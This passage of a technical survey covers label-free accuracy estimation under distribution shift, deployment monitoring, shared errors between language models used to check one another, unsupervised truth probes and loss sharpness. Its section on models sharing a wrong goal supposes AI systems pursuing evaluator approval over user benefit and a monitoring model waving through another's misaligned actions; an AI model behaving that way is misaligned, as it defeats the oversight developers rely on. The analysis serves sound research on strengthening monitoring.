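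The researchers tried three ways of making the fine-tuned copies differ: giving each copy a different random starting point for its last layer (the "linear head"), showing it the training data in a different order, or training it on a different random tenth of the data. They tested these on the image model CLIP and the language models GPT-2 and OPT. Only random heads reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. The table gives the average error of ALine-D as a percentage of the true score, not in percentage points.

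| New data | Random heads | Data order | Data subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs | 14.6% | 37.0% | 35.9% |
| Questions about Amazon reviews | 6.3% | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Questions about Reddit posts | 3.5% | 9.6% | 13.9% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 11.7% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

The other two methods, which varied only the data order or only the data subset, produced copies that agreed too much on OOD data. Accuracy falls under these shifts, so the agreement and accuracy lines can match only if agreement falls too, which requires the models to make different mistakes. Instead, the agreement line was close to the diagonal, where OOD agreement equals ID agreement, and a developer would conclude that almost no accuracy had been lost. On the image tasks, agreement was still strongly linear, so the built-in check would not have caught the mistake. *Decomposing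 and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) examines the same problem of false agreement in language models.

Developers can also combine models built on different foundation models. These mixed groups also showed matching lines on the language tasks. Mixing is riskier for images, because earlier work found that image models pretrained on different datasets can have the same ID accuracy but different OOD accuracy.

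### Accuracy on the wrong line

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that ID and OOD accuracy can even correlate negatively, so that the model with the best ID accuracy tends to be among the worst on OOD data. They attribute this to a combination of label noise (wrong labels in the training data) and nuisance features (features irrelevant to the task).

A network trained until it fits every label must memorize any incorrect labels. The features that determine the class cannot explain these labels, so the network fits them using nuisance features. This does little harm on in-distribution data, where nuisance features vary as they did in training, but a shift that moves many of them in an unfavourable direction can change the network's predictions. Shortcuts add to the problem, because a network that relies on an easy shortcut may make little use of the features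 that determine the class and treat them as nuisance features too.

Sanyal and colleagues tested this on satellite images. They linked the type of object to its region, corrupted each training label with 50% probability, and trained more than 400 networks in various configurations. Among networks that fitted all the noisy labels, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy were negatively correlated. The correlation was positive without label noise, and positive but weaker among networks that had not fitted all the noise. In a second experiment, on handwritten digits whose colour was a shortcut, the correlation was positive with little label noise and became negative with more.

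They also prove a bound for linear classifiers. Suppose a classifier uses *k* nuisance features, with weights between τ and *M* in size. Let γ be the average push of the shift against those weights, σ the spread of the shift in each feature, and *C* the classifier's largest score for any input it labels positive. If *C* is at most τγ*k*, the shift flips the label of such an input with probability at least 1 − *e*^(−Γ), where

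Γ = *k*(τγ − *C*/*k*)² / (2σ²*M*²).

In an invented example, every nuisance weight is 0.1, γ is 0.5, σ is 1 and *C* is 2. With 50 nuisance features, Γ is 0.25 and the shift flips at least 22% of the positive answers on average. With 100 features, Γ is 4.5 and that minimum rises to 99%. Many small pushes in the same direction add up, while the random variation in them largely cancels.

More training data does not necessarily improve OOD accuracy. In simulations with a fixed share of wrong labels, larger training sets contained more wrong labels, and the classifier used more nuisance features to fit them. Its ID accuracy rose while its OOD accuracy fell.

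Sanyal and colleagues did not test whether agreement would reveal the harm from label noise, and Baek and colleagues left negative correlations for later work. If the networks memorized the noise through different nuisance features, a shift would make them disagree, and the agreement line might weaken or even slope downwards. But networks trained on the same wrong labels could learn similar nuisance features and make the same mistakes. On a two-class task such as the coloured digits, two networks that are both wrong necessarily agree. High agreement therefore doesn't prove that the noise did no harm, and a developer who suspects label noise has reason to stop training before the network fits every label.

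### Failures hidden by an average

Models' ID and OOD accuracy can also correlate positively across a whole OOD dataset but negatively on much of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such subsets with a method called OODSelect. They recorded which OOD examples each model classified correctly, then searched for a fixed number of examples on which the models' accuracy correlated as negatively as possible with their ID accuracy. They chose the examples using some of the models and tested the result on others.

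Their most striking case involves 1,800 models that classify chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. The models were trained on four collections of X-rays and tested on a fifth, which served as OOD data. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 OOD images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. Models with higher ID accuracy thus tended to be less accurate on most of the images, but they did so much better on the rest that their overall OOD accuracy still tended to be higher. They did worse, in particular, on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs.

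A search for negative correlations might find them anywhere. However, random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the result. The size of the largest subset with a negative correlation also varied widely, from about half of the data in a collection of online comments to only 6% in PACS, a set of pictures in different artistic styles.

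An agreement line fitted to a whole dataset could hide the same failures, because it estimates average accuracy. A developer who knows the relevant groups in advance can fit a separate line to each group without labels. But OODSelect needs OOD labels to find its subsets, so it cannot identify those groups before deployment.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that accuracy-on-the-line is common because popular benchmarks lack shifts that make a model's shortcuts hurt its accuracy. If so, the good record of agreement comes largely from shifts on which it was likely to work. There is least evidence for the case that worries developers most, in which many models have learned the same shortcut and the shift breaks it.

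### Monitoring a classifier in use

Sometimes a developer needs only an alarm when a deployed model gets worse, not an accuracy estimate. Many alarms respond to any change in the inputs, including harmless ones. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), which uses disagreement to pick out the harmful changes. It needs one network instead of several, and does not need the training data after deployment.

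D3M uses a network with a Bayesian last layer, which produces a probability distribution over the class scores for each input. Sampling from this distribution gives alternative sets of answers. D3M draws many such sets for a batch of unlabelled inputs and records the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the network's normal answers. Before deployment, it repeats this on many random batches of ID data to find which rates are usual. If the developer accepts false alarms on 10% of ID batches, D3M sets its threshold at the disagreement rate that 10% of them exceed. During deployment, it raises an alarm when a new batch's rate reaches the threshold.

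Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the share of batches on which it raised an alarm, across training runs with a false alarm rate below 10% on ID data.

| New data | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records, other hospitals | 0.38 ± 0.19 | 0.25 ± 0.28 | 0.69 ± 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.40 ± 0.10 | 0.45 ± 0.10 | 0.74 ± 0.12 |
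| Camelyon17 | 0.89 ± 0.20 | 0.93 ± 0.05 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |

With batches of 50, D3M detected nearly every bad batch on Camelyon17, the same hospital shift on which ALine-D's estimate was off by over 5 points. This suggests that detecting that a model has got worse can be easier than measuring how much. Detectron, an older method that also uses disagreement, did better on CIFAR-10.1 (0.83) and the heart records (0.82), but it needs the training data and further training for each test. D3M's results on the heart records varied so much between runs that a single run could miss most of the failures.

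GEMINI, a Canadian dataset of hospital records, provided a test with both harmless and harmful shifts. The task was to predict which patients would die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little accuracy in later years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm, while methods that measure only changes in the inputs often did. Another model, trained on patients aged 18 to 52, got worse as the researchers mixed in patients over 85. D3M and the other methods detected this more often as the share of older patients grew.

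D3M's guarantees assume covariate shift. Its limit on false alarms holds for in-distribution batches, but it covers harmless shifts only under further assumptions. According to Nguyen and colleagues, D3M does not yet work for language models that classify by following a prompt, because it relies on a specially trained last layer.

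## Agreement between language models that make the same mistakes

Developers often use one language model to check another. The checking model may grade answers, filter training data or monitor deployed models for bad behaviour, and a person usually reviews a case only if the checking model flags it. When both models make the same mistake, it isn't flagged. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured how often this happens and how much of it a developer could detect without labels. Agreement-on-the-line uses agreement to estimate average accuracy, whereas the question here is whether agreement on a particular claim is a good reason to believe it.

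### False agreement

The researchers gave 15 openly available models, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, true and false claims from five datasets. Some claims were simple facts about cities or numbers, some answered questions that invite common misconceptions, and others concerned a passage or a film review. Each model judged the claims separately. False agreement means that both models accept the same false claim, and its rate is a share of all the false claims. If the models accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate is

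FA = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) · √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. The first term is 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%. The two square roots are 0.300 and 0.218, so a correlation of 0.3 adds about 2 percentage points.

| Error correlation | False agreement | Share of the better model's errors that the other exposes |
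|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69, the highest possible here | 5% | 0% |

False agreement cannot exceed 5%, the error rate of the better model. If it reaches 5%, the weaker model accepts every false claim that the better one accepts, so checking catches none of them. The two error rates alone therefore don't determine whether checking is useful.

### A minimum that needs no labels

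The formula needs labels because it counts only false claims. Gorbett and colleagues therefore propose the consistency floor, a lower bound that needs no labels. They pair each claim with a complement, so that exactly one of the two is true. One claim might be that 61 is smaller than 72, and its complement that 61 is larger. If two models each accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, whichever one that is. The floor is the share of pairs on which this happens.

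In their example, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. False agreement is 10% and the floor is 6%, so a developer without labels knows that the models share at least 6 errors.

The other 4 errors go undetected because they are consistent. A model that accepts "larger" and rejects "smaller" has the arithmetic backwards, but it doesn't contradict itself. If two models both do this, their verdicts look just like correct ones. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the floor is the highest minimum that unlabelled verdicts alone can guarantee. The reason resembles the general impossibility argument, since swapping which claim in a pair is true would turn a shared right answer into a shared error without changing either model's verdicts.

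The less often models contradict themselves, the less false agreement the floor can detect, however many errors they share. Across the four datasets with suitable pairs, the floor accounted for 71% to 98% of the false agreement in the models' own answers, but much of that came from a tendency to say yes to everything. After the researchers corrected for this bias, the range fell to 30% to 78%. On the three harder datasets, 8% to 37% of what both models accepted after this correction was false, but the floor could establish only 2% to 11%.

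### Probes and model families

A model's activations sometimes contain information that its answers do not express, so two models might share fewer errors if a developer read their activations instead. Gorbett and colleagues tested this by training two kinds of probe on labelled claims. The mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and the other probe uses logistic regression. For a fair comparison, they set the threshold for each model's answers so that the answers and the probe accepted the same number of claims.

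| Judgements compared | Chance overlap, *p*₁*p*₂ | Overlap from correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, matched to mass-mean probes | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Mass-mean probes | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| Answers, matched to logistic probes | 10.5% | 4.0% | 14.5% |
| Logistic probes | 4.6% | 4.2% | 8.8% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from a drop in chance overlap, because the probes are more accurate than the answers. The probes' errors are no more independent than the answers' errors. The average correlation was 0.28 for mass-mean probes and 0.25 for the answers. Part of the gain in accuracy may come from training the probes on labelled data, which was not done for the answers.

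Another common precaution is to choose a checker from a different model family. With mass-mean probes, errors were less correlated across families (0.26) than within them (0.36), but false agreement was only slightly lower (8.9% versus 9.8%). With logistic probes, false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). Correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, so reducing it modestly has little effect. Choosing models only for their independence can even increase false agreement. On the simple facts, the pair of models with the least correlated errors had a false agreement rate of 4.9%, while the best pair's rate was 0.6%. The less correlated models were also less accurate, so their errors coincided by chance more often, which outweighed the benefit of lower correlation.

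### Finding the shared errors

A developer who knows how many errors two models share still needs to find out which claims to review. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on both models' activations to pick out false claims among those that both probes accepted. With mass-mean probes, it reached an AUROC of 0.82 on held-out claims from the same dataset. When they trained the probes and the detector on four datasets and tested them on the fifth, the average AUROC was 0.64 with mass-mean probes and 0.66 with logistic probes. In this test, 67 of the 428 combinations of model pair and dataset scored below 0.5 with mass-mean probes, so following the detector would have been worse than choosing claims at random.

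Using both models' activations gave the detector no advantage, since training it on the better single model's activations worked at least as well. Ordinary truth probes did better still, with an AUROC of 0.90 on the same task. The detector had apparently learned to recognize falsehood rather than anything specific to shared errors.

A simpler score ranks the accepted claims by how close the less confident of the two probes was to rejecting them. It reached 0.77 with logistic probes and 0.71 with mass-mean probes, and needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes. It looks better than the transferred detector, but the comparison favours it because its probes were trained on labelled claims from the same dataset, which a developer wouldn't have for a truly new kind of claim.

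### Errors in more capable models

Two studies from 2025 suggest that shared error will remain a problem as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. The rate was higher for pairs of more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers.

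Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so the measure is (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ)/(1 − *c*ₑ), where *c*ₒ is the observed agreement, computed from the probabilities the models assign to each option, and *c*ₑ is the agreement expected from independent models that are equally accurate. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

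False agreement can fall even as errors become more correlated, because better models also make fewer errors. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.2, and their successors each accept 5%, with a correlation of 0.6. By the formula, false agreement falls from 7.2% to 3.1% of false claims. But the share of one model's errors on which the other model disagrees also falls, from 64% to 38%. The successors are safer to rely on overall, but checking one against the other is less useful.

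Language models can also be biased toward similar models when they judge answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' free-form answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine tended to give higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the analysis controlled for the judged models' accuracy.

### Larger panels

Adding models helps less when their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes, *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ), where *k* is the number of models and ρ is now the average correlation. For these nine models, this is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of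 models with the same average correlation would provide only about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, that answer was right 91% of the time. Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct and deliberately included items on which people disagreed. Still, a developer who assumed that unanimous answers were almost certainly right would be overconfident.

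For three or more models, pairwise error correlations do not determine how often all of them fail on the same question. For example, on a set of four questions, model A might be wrong on questions 1 and 2, and model B on 1 and 3. If model C is wrong on 1 and 4, all three fail on question 1. If C is instead wrong on 2 and 3, there is no question on which all three fail. In both cases each model makes two errors and each pair shares exactly one, so the pairwise correlations are identical.

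Chen (2026) found in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted only 2.3%, so the models shared more failures than those correlations revealed. The size of the gap is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems. No method that picks one of the models' answers, by voting or otherwise, can be right when every answer is wrong.

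### Searching for truth without labels

The truth probes above were the best detectors of shared error, but they needed labelled claims. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth in a model's activations without any. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts with unlabelled yes-or-no questions and has four steps:

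1. Write each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the model's activations for both versions.
2. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each of them, and do the same for the "No" versions. This removes most of the difference that comes from the words themselves.
3. Define a probe that turns the activations for the two versions into probabilities of being true, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻.
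4. Adjust the probe to make [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)² as small as possible on average.

The first part of that expression is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second part discourages the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Even a perfect fit does not determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues used the labels to decide which end means "true" in their tests, but also described a way to do it without labels.

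Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one option. The researchers also tried to mislead the models with a list of wrongly answered questions. This lowered one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS on the same model remained accurate, at 83.8%. This suggests that CCS could help detect when a model's answers depart from what it has learned.

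The main objection is that many things besides truth are consistent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can achieve zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe achieves zero loss if it gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 when the question has an even number of words, and does the reverse when the number is odd.

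The proof does not establish that CCS would learn such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They inserted a sentence into film reviews saying whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive, and chose her opinion at random. CCS then mostly detected Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive, as did two other unsupervised methods. The researchers expect stricter consistency tests to have similar trouble, because a capable model can represent other people's beliefs, which may be just as consistent as its own knowledge.

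Schouten and Bloem (2025) help explain these results in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*. They found that the second part of the loss pushes the probe towards directions in which the activations vary most. CCS therefore works well when truth is the most prominent difference between the two versions, and can fail when something else is. A low loss does not rule out this failure. When Gorbett and colleagues fitted CCS probes, the runs with the lowest loss could be ones that detected only whether a prompt ended in "Yes" or "No".

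Later work has not solved the problem. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a correction meant to remove other prominent features before the search. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS and several alternatives, and experimented less fully with that correction. They found no reliable method. When they added a character's opinion to arithmetic problems, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. When they asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted the statements mainly by political leaning.

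Some concepts may not be prominent in the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. A different unsupervised method failed this test, as its designers expected, because the model did not associate mentioning the sun with poem quality.

### If two models share a wrong goal

These studies measured errors of fact and judgement, so applying their results to goals is an inference. Two models could both learn to do what an evaluator would approve of, when their developers wanted them to do what helps the user. Similar training data could make this more likely, because it may leave the intended goal ambiguous in the same way for both. If one model with this wrong goal then checked the other's actions, both would tend to accept the same actions as what the developers intended when they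 were not, and false agreement would approach its maximum.

The consistency floor would probably miss most of this, since a model can pursue a wrong goal without contradicting itself. Greater capability might not help either. More accurate probes reduced false agreement about facts, but a model can get better at predicting the evaluator without getting closer to the intended goal. If the evaluator's approval is more prominent in the activations than the user's benefit, an unsupervised probe might find approval instead.

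Disagreement between the models would still help developers find cases worth labelling. But they would also need to label some of the cases on which the models agree, because the models can make the same mistake.

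## Sharpness of the loss

Sharpness measures how much the training loss rises when the model's weights change slightly, and its opposite is flatness. It is a source-only signal and requires only one model, so it doesn't rely on agreement between models, which can mislead a developer when the models have all learned the same mistake.

The usual argument for flatness treats the loss as a landscape over the possible weights, with training ending near the bottom of a valley. New data has a somewhat different landscape, as if the valley had moved. The old weights would still have a low loss in a wide, flat valley, but in a narrow one they might be partway up the side. The argument assumes that the valley moves only a little, and a shift that breaks a shortcut can change the loss far more, however flat the valley was.

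### Defining sharpness

Let *L*(*w*) be the training loss at weights *w*, let *δ* be a change to the weights, and let ρ be a small number. There are two common definitions:

- Average-case sharpness is the mean of *L*(*w* + *δ*) − *L*(*w*) when each entry of *δ* is random, with standard deviation ρ.
- Worst-case sharpness is the largest value of *L*(*w* + *δ*) − *L*(*w*) when no entry of *δ* exceeds ρ in size.

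Both have a flaw, which a network with two weights can illustrate. The network multiplies its input by *u* and then by *v*. Its only training example has input 1 and correct output 1, so its loss is (*uv* − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function, with zero loss. The table shows their worst-case sharpness under two rules for how far the weights may change.

| Weights (*u*, *v*) | Largest change to each weight | Worst output | Sharpness |
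|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.1 | 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 | 0.044 |
| (10, 0.1) | 0.1 | 10.1 × 0.2 = 2.02 | 1.040 |
| (1, 1) | 10% of its size | 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 | 0.044 |
| (10, 0.1) | 10% of its size | 11 × 0.11 = 1.21 | 0.044 |

With a fixed limit of 0.1, the second set of weights looks 24 times sharper than the first, although the two networks give the same output for every input. Adaptive sharpness corrects this by limiting each change to a fraction of the weight's own size, so the limit for each weight *wᵢ* is ρ|*wᵢ*| instead of ρ.

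Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of a classifier's output scores. Once a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying all its scores by a constant greater than 1 lowers the loss and the sharpness without changing its predictions. Logit normalization removes this effect by dividing the scores for each input by their standard deviation.

### Tests on modern networks

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested adaptive sharpness on three collections of models. The first contained 56 vision transformers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with different settings. Their ID error ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. The second contained the image model CLIP and 71 versions of it fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings. The OOD data for both came from five other image datasets,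 including sketches and artistic renditions of the same kinds of object.

The third collection contained 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the MNLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seed and had nearly the same ID accuracy. The OOD data, HANS, consists of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shared words or phrases. On one part of HANS, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, so there were large differences for a good signal to predict.

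The researchers measured rank correlation with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that sharpness and test error rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. τ is positive if flatter models tend to have lower test error, and negative if sharper models do. The table gives τ for worst-case adaptive sharpness, which earlier work had suggested was one of the most promising versions of sharpness.

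| Models | Logit normalization | ID data | OOD datasets, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers | yes | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.09 |
| 56 vision transformers | no | −0.42 | −0.45 to −0.27 |
| 72 CLIP models | yes | 0.04 | −0.47 to −0.10 |
| 72 CLIP models | no | 0.20 | −0.58 to 0.08 |
| 50 BERT models | yes | 0.04 | −0.21 to −0.09 |
| 50 BERT models | no | 0.04 | −0.24 to −0.07 |

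Almost all the OOD correlations are near zero or negative. The value of −0.58 comes from ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers often get wrong. In about 79% of pairs of CLIP models, the sharper model did better on those photographs.

Other versions of sharpness gave different results. For the 56 vision transformers, average-case sharpness with logit normalization had OOD correlations of 0.31 to 0.44, as the flatness argument predicts, but without normalization the correlations were −0.60 to −0.40. Even with normalization, the correlations were near zero (−0.11 to −0.06) for transformers pretrained on a larger image collection. A developer without OOD labels would not know which version to trust, and ID data might not help. For example, when sharpness was measured without normalization, flatter CLIP models had slightly lower ID error but much higher error on ImageNet-A.

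### Why training choices drive the correlation

Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute much of this to the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. High learning rates tend to produce flatter minima. In networks trained from scratch, they can also improve generalization, so flatter models are then more accurate. Fine-tuning can reverse this relation. CLIP learned its features from a much larger dataset than ImageNet, and fine-tuning with a high learning rate changes those features more. The resulting models are flatter but less accurate on sketches and renditions.

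Other settings also affect sharpness. Among the 56 vision transformers, normalized sharpness mainly separated models trained with and without dropout or a similar technique, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The two groups did not show a corresponding difference in test error.

In a more controlled experiment, the researchers trained 200 convolutional networks (ResNets) and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets with the same data augmentation, flatter networks had lower ID error, but across all the ResNets, τ was only 0.30 with logit normalization and −0.36 without it. On corrupted photographs, the values were 0.18 and −0.42. The transformers showed no strong positive correlation, even among networks with the same augmentation. Sharpness may therefore help compare runs of a single training recipe, but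 it is a poor way to choose between recipes.

A simple linear model suggests that no definition of sharpness could work for every dataset. With suitable scaling, the model's average-case sharpness is the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, and its worst-case sharpness is the largest of those values. Suppose the coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) fit the training data equally well. Average-case sharpness is 1 for the first set and 2 for the second, while worst-case sharpness is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The first set is therefore less sharp by the average-case definition, which is appropriate if only a few inputs matter, and the second is less sharp by the worst-case definition, which is appropriate if many do. To choose a definition, a developer would already have to know whether few or many inputs matter.

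### The case for flatness

There is also theory in favour of flatness. Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, divide all possible examples into *K* cells and prove that, with probability at least 1 − *p*,

OOD loss ≤ training loss + *Md* + 2ε + 3*M*√[(2*K* ln 2 + 2 ln(2/*p*))/*n*].

*M* is the largest possible loss and *n* is the number of training examples. The distance *d* is the sum, over all cells, of the difference between the share of training examples and the share of OOD examples in the cell. The term ε is the most that the loss can differ between a training example and another point in its cell. Zou and colleagues show that low sharpness keeps ε small. For this step they assume a network with one hidden layer whose first set of weights is random and fixed. They also assume that the loss varies smoothly within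 each cell and that the training example with the highest loss in each cell is close to a point where the loss is lowest.

A developer needs OOD labels to compute *d* for new data, because a cell contains inputs together with their labels. The bound's last term can also be very large. In one of the paper's experiments, *K* is 1,000 and *n* is 500, which makes that term about 5*M*, or five times the largest possible loss. At those values the bound guarantees nothing about the actual error, although it is tighter than the older bound the paper compares it with.

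Their experiments do favour flatness. They trained small networks on handwritten digits rotated by various angles and tested them on an angle left out of training. Flatter networks were more accurate, though the shift was mild because the test angles they plotted lay between training angles. In a second experiment, they fitted a linear model with different penalties on large coefficients, then gradually rotated the true coefficients away from those in training. Heavier penalties gave flatter solutions and smaller OOD losses. But heavier penalties also shrink the predictions towards zero, which by itself limits the loss when the true coefficients point the other way.

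Newer definitions may also do better. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes one and reports that it correlates strongly with generalization. *Flatness After All?* (Shoham and Mor-Yosef, 2025) uses a smooth count of the directions in which the loss curves. It shows that this count captures the expected gap between training and ID test performance if the model is calibrated and meets some further conditions. However, the result applies only to ID data.

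Perhaps the best practical argument is that training methods designed to find flat minima often work. The best known is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each step, SAM finds the small weight change that raises the loss most, then updates the weights to reduce the loss at that point. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) compares ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with and without SAM, using ten matched random seeds. SAM raised average accuracy from 72.0% to 79.4% on in-distribution data and from 58.6% to 66.3% on corrupted photographs.

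Yet the networks trained with SAM were sharper. Average sharpness rose from 35 to 75 on one measure that rescaling between layers does not affect. Adding data augmentation to SAM raised accuracy on corrupted photographs to 71.4% and sharpness to 4,971. The pattern did not always hold. SAM made networks slightly flatter on a larger dataset, TinyImageNet, and weight decay, another common technique, increased sharpness on CIFAR-10 without improving accuracy. Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharpness reflects how complex or tightly constrained the learned function is. In a small classification task, moving the two classes closer together made networks sharper, even though every network still classified all the test data correctly.

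### Flat models that do not generalize

The flattest models can also fail to generalize, which the sharp but accurate networks did not show. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) prove this for some two-layer networks in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*. In their task, each input is a list of *d* numbers, all either 1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two.

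If the first layer has no bias terms (constants added to its sums), all the flattest networks that fit the training data generalize well, given enough data. With bias terms, one of the flattest networks memorizes the training set. It has one hidden neuron for each training example, which responds only to that example. Its error rate is 1 − *n*/2^*d* for *n* training examples and *d* two-valued numbers per input. With *n* = 100 and *d* = 30, it is wrong on all but 100 of about a billion possible inputs. Another network with the same minimal sharpness makes no errors, so sharpness cannot distinguish the two.

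Wen and colleagues expected SAM to fail whenever such memorizing solutions exist. It did fail for the network with bias terms, but when they added a simplified form of layer normalization, which rescales the hidden activations, SAM found a network that generalized, even though equally flat networks that do not generalize still existed. Some other effect of SAM must have guided training to the good solution. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) proposes one candidate. It finds that, in a simplified model of in-context learning, SAM is less biased towards simple features than ordinary training.

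Sharpness also depends on the data used to measure it. According to *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), the solutions that networks reach with large training sets often look sharp when measured on smaller sets, but they generalize better than the flat solutions that the smaller sets produce.

### Loss barriers between models

Another feature of the loss landscape did better on the BERT models. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) used models from the same collection as Andriushchenko and colleagues, but looked at the loss between models instead of around each one. They mixed the weights of two models in varying proportions, *αw*₁ + (1 − *α*)*w*₂, and measured the loss of each mixture on ID data. If two models each have a loss of 0.4 and an equal mixture has a loss of 0.7, a barrier of at least 0.3 separates them. Their measure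 of the distance between two models, the convexity gap, is the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between them.

When they grouped the models by this distance, they found two clusters. Models in the smaller cluster tended to ignore word order, so they accepted that "the dog scared the cat" implies "the cat scared the dog". Models in the larger cluster usually avoided this mistake but were more likely to assume that a sentence implies any complete clause within it. Such a model might conclude from "if the dog barked, the cat ran" that the dog barked. A model's position relative to the two clusters predicted its accuracy on the word-order test much better than the sharpness of its loss did.

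Clusters also predicted OOD accuracy in a second task, judging whether two questions are duplicates. In this task, models near the centre of a cluster moved closer to that centre as training continued, so a developer might detect the learned rule early. But some models near the boundary moved to the better cluster.

Finding the clusters requires no OOD labels, but deciding which cluster is better does. In the sentence task, that decision also depends on which mistake matters more. Juneja and colleagues also note that the clusters differed in ID accuracy, so an ordinary test would have given part of the same information. Earlier studies of image classifiers usually found no such barriers between models fine-tuned from the same starting point. A low barrier is therefore weak evidence of safety, since all the models may have learned the same wrong rule. A high barrier is more useful because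 a developer can learn from it that the training data allowed more than one rule.

### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a more recent measure of flatness. It comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical account of models in which many different weights can produce the same function. Let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε approaches zero, the LLC is the limit of

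λ = −log₂[*V*(ε/2) / *V*(ε)].

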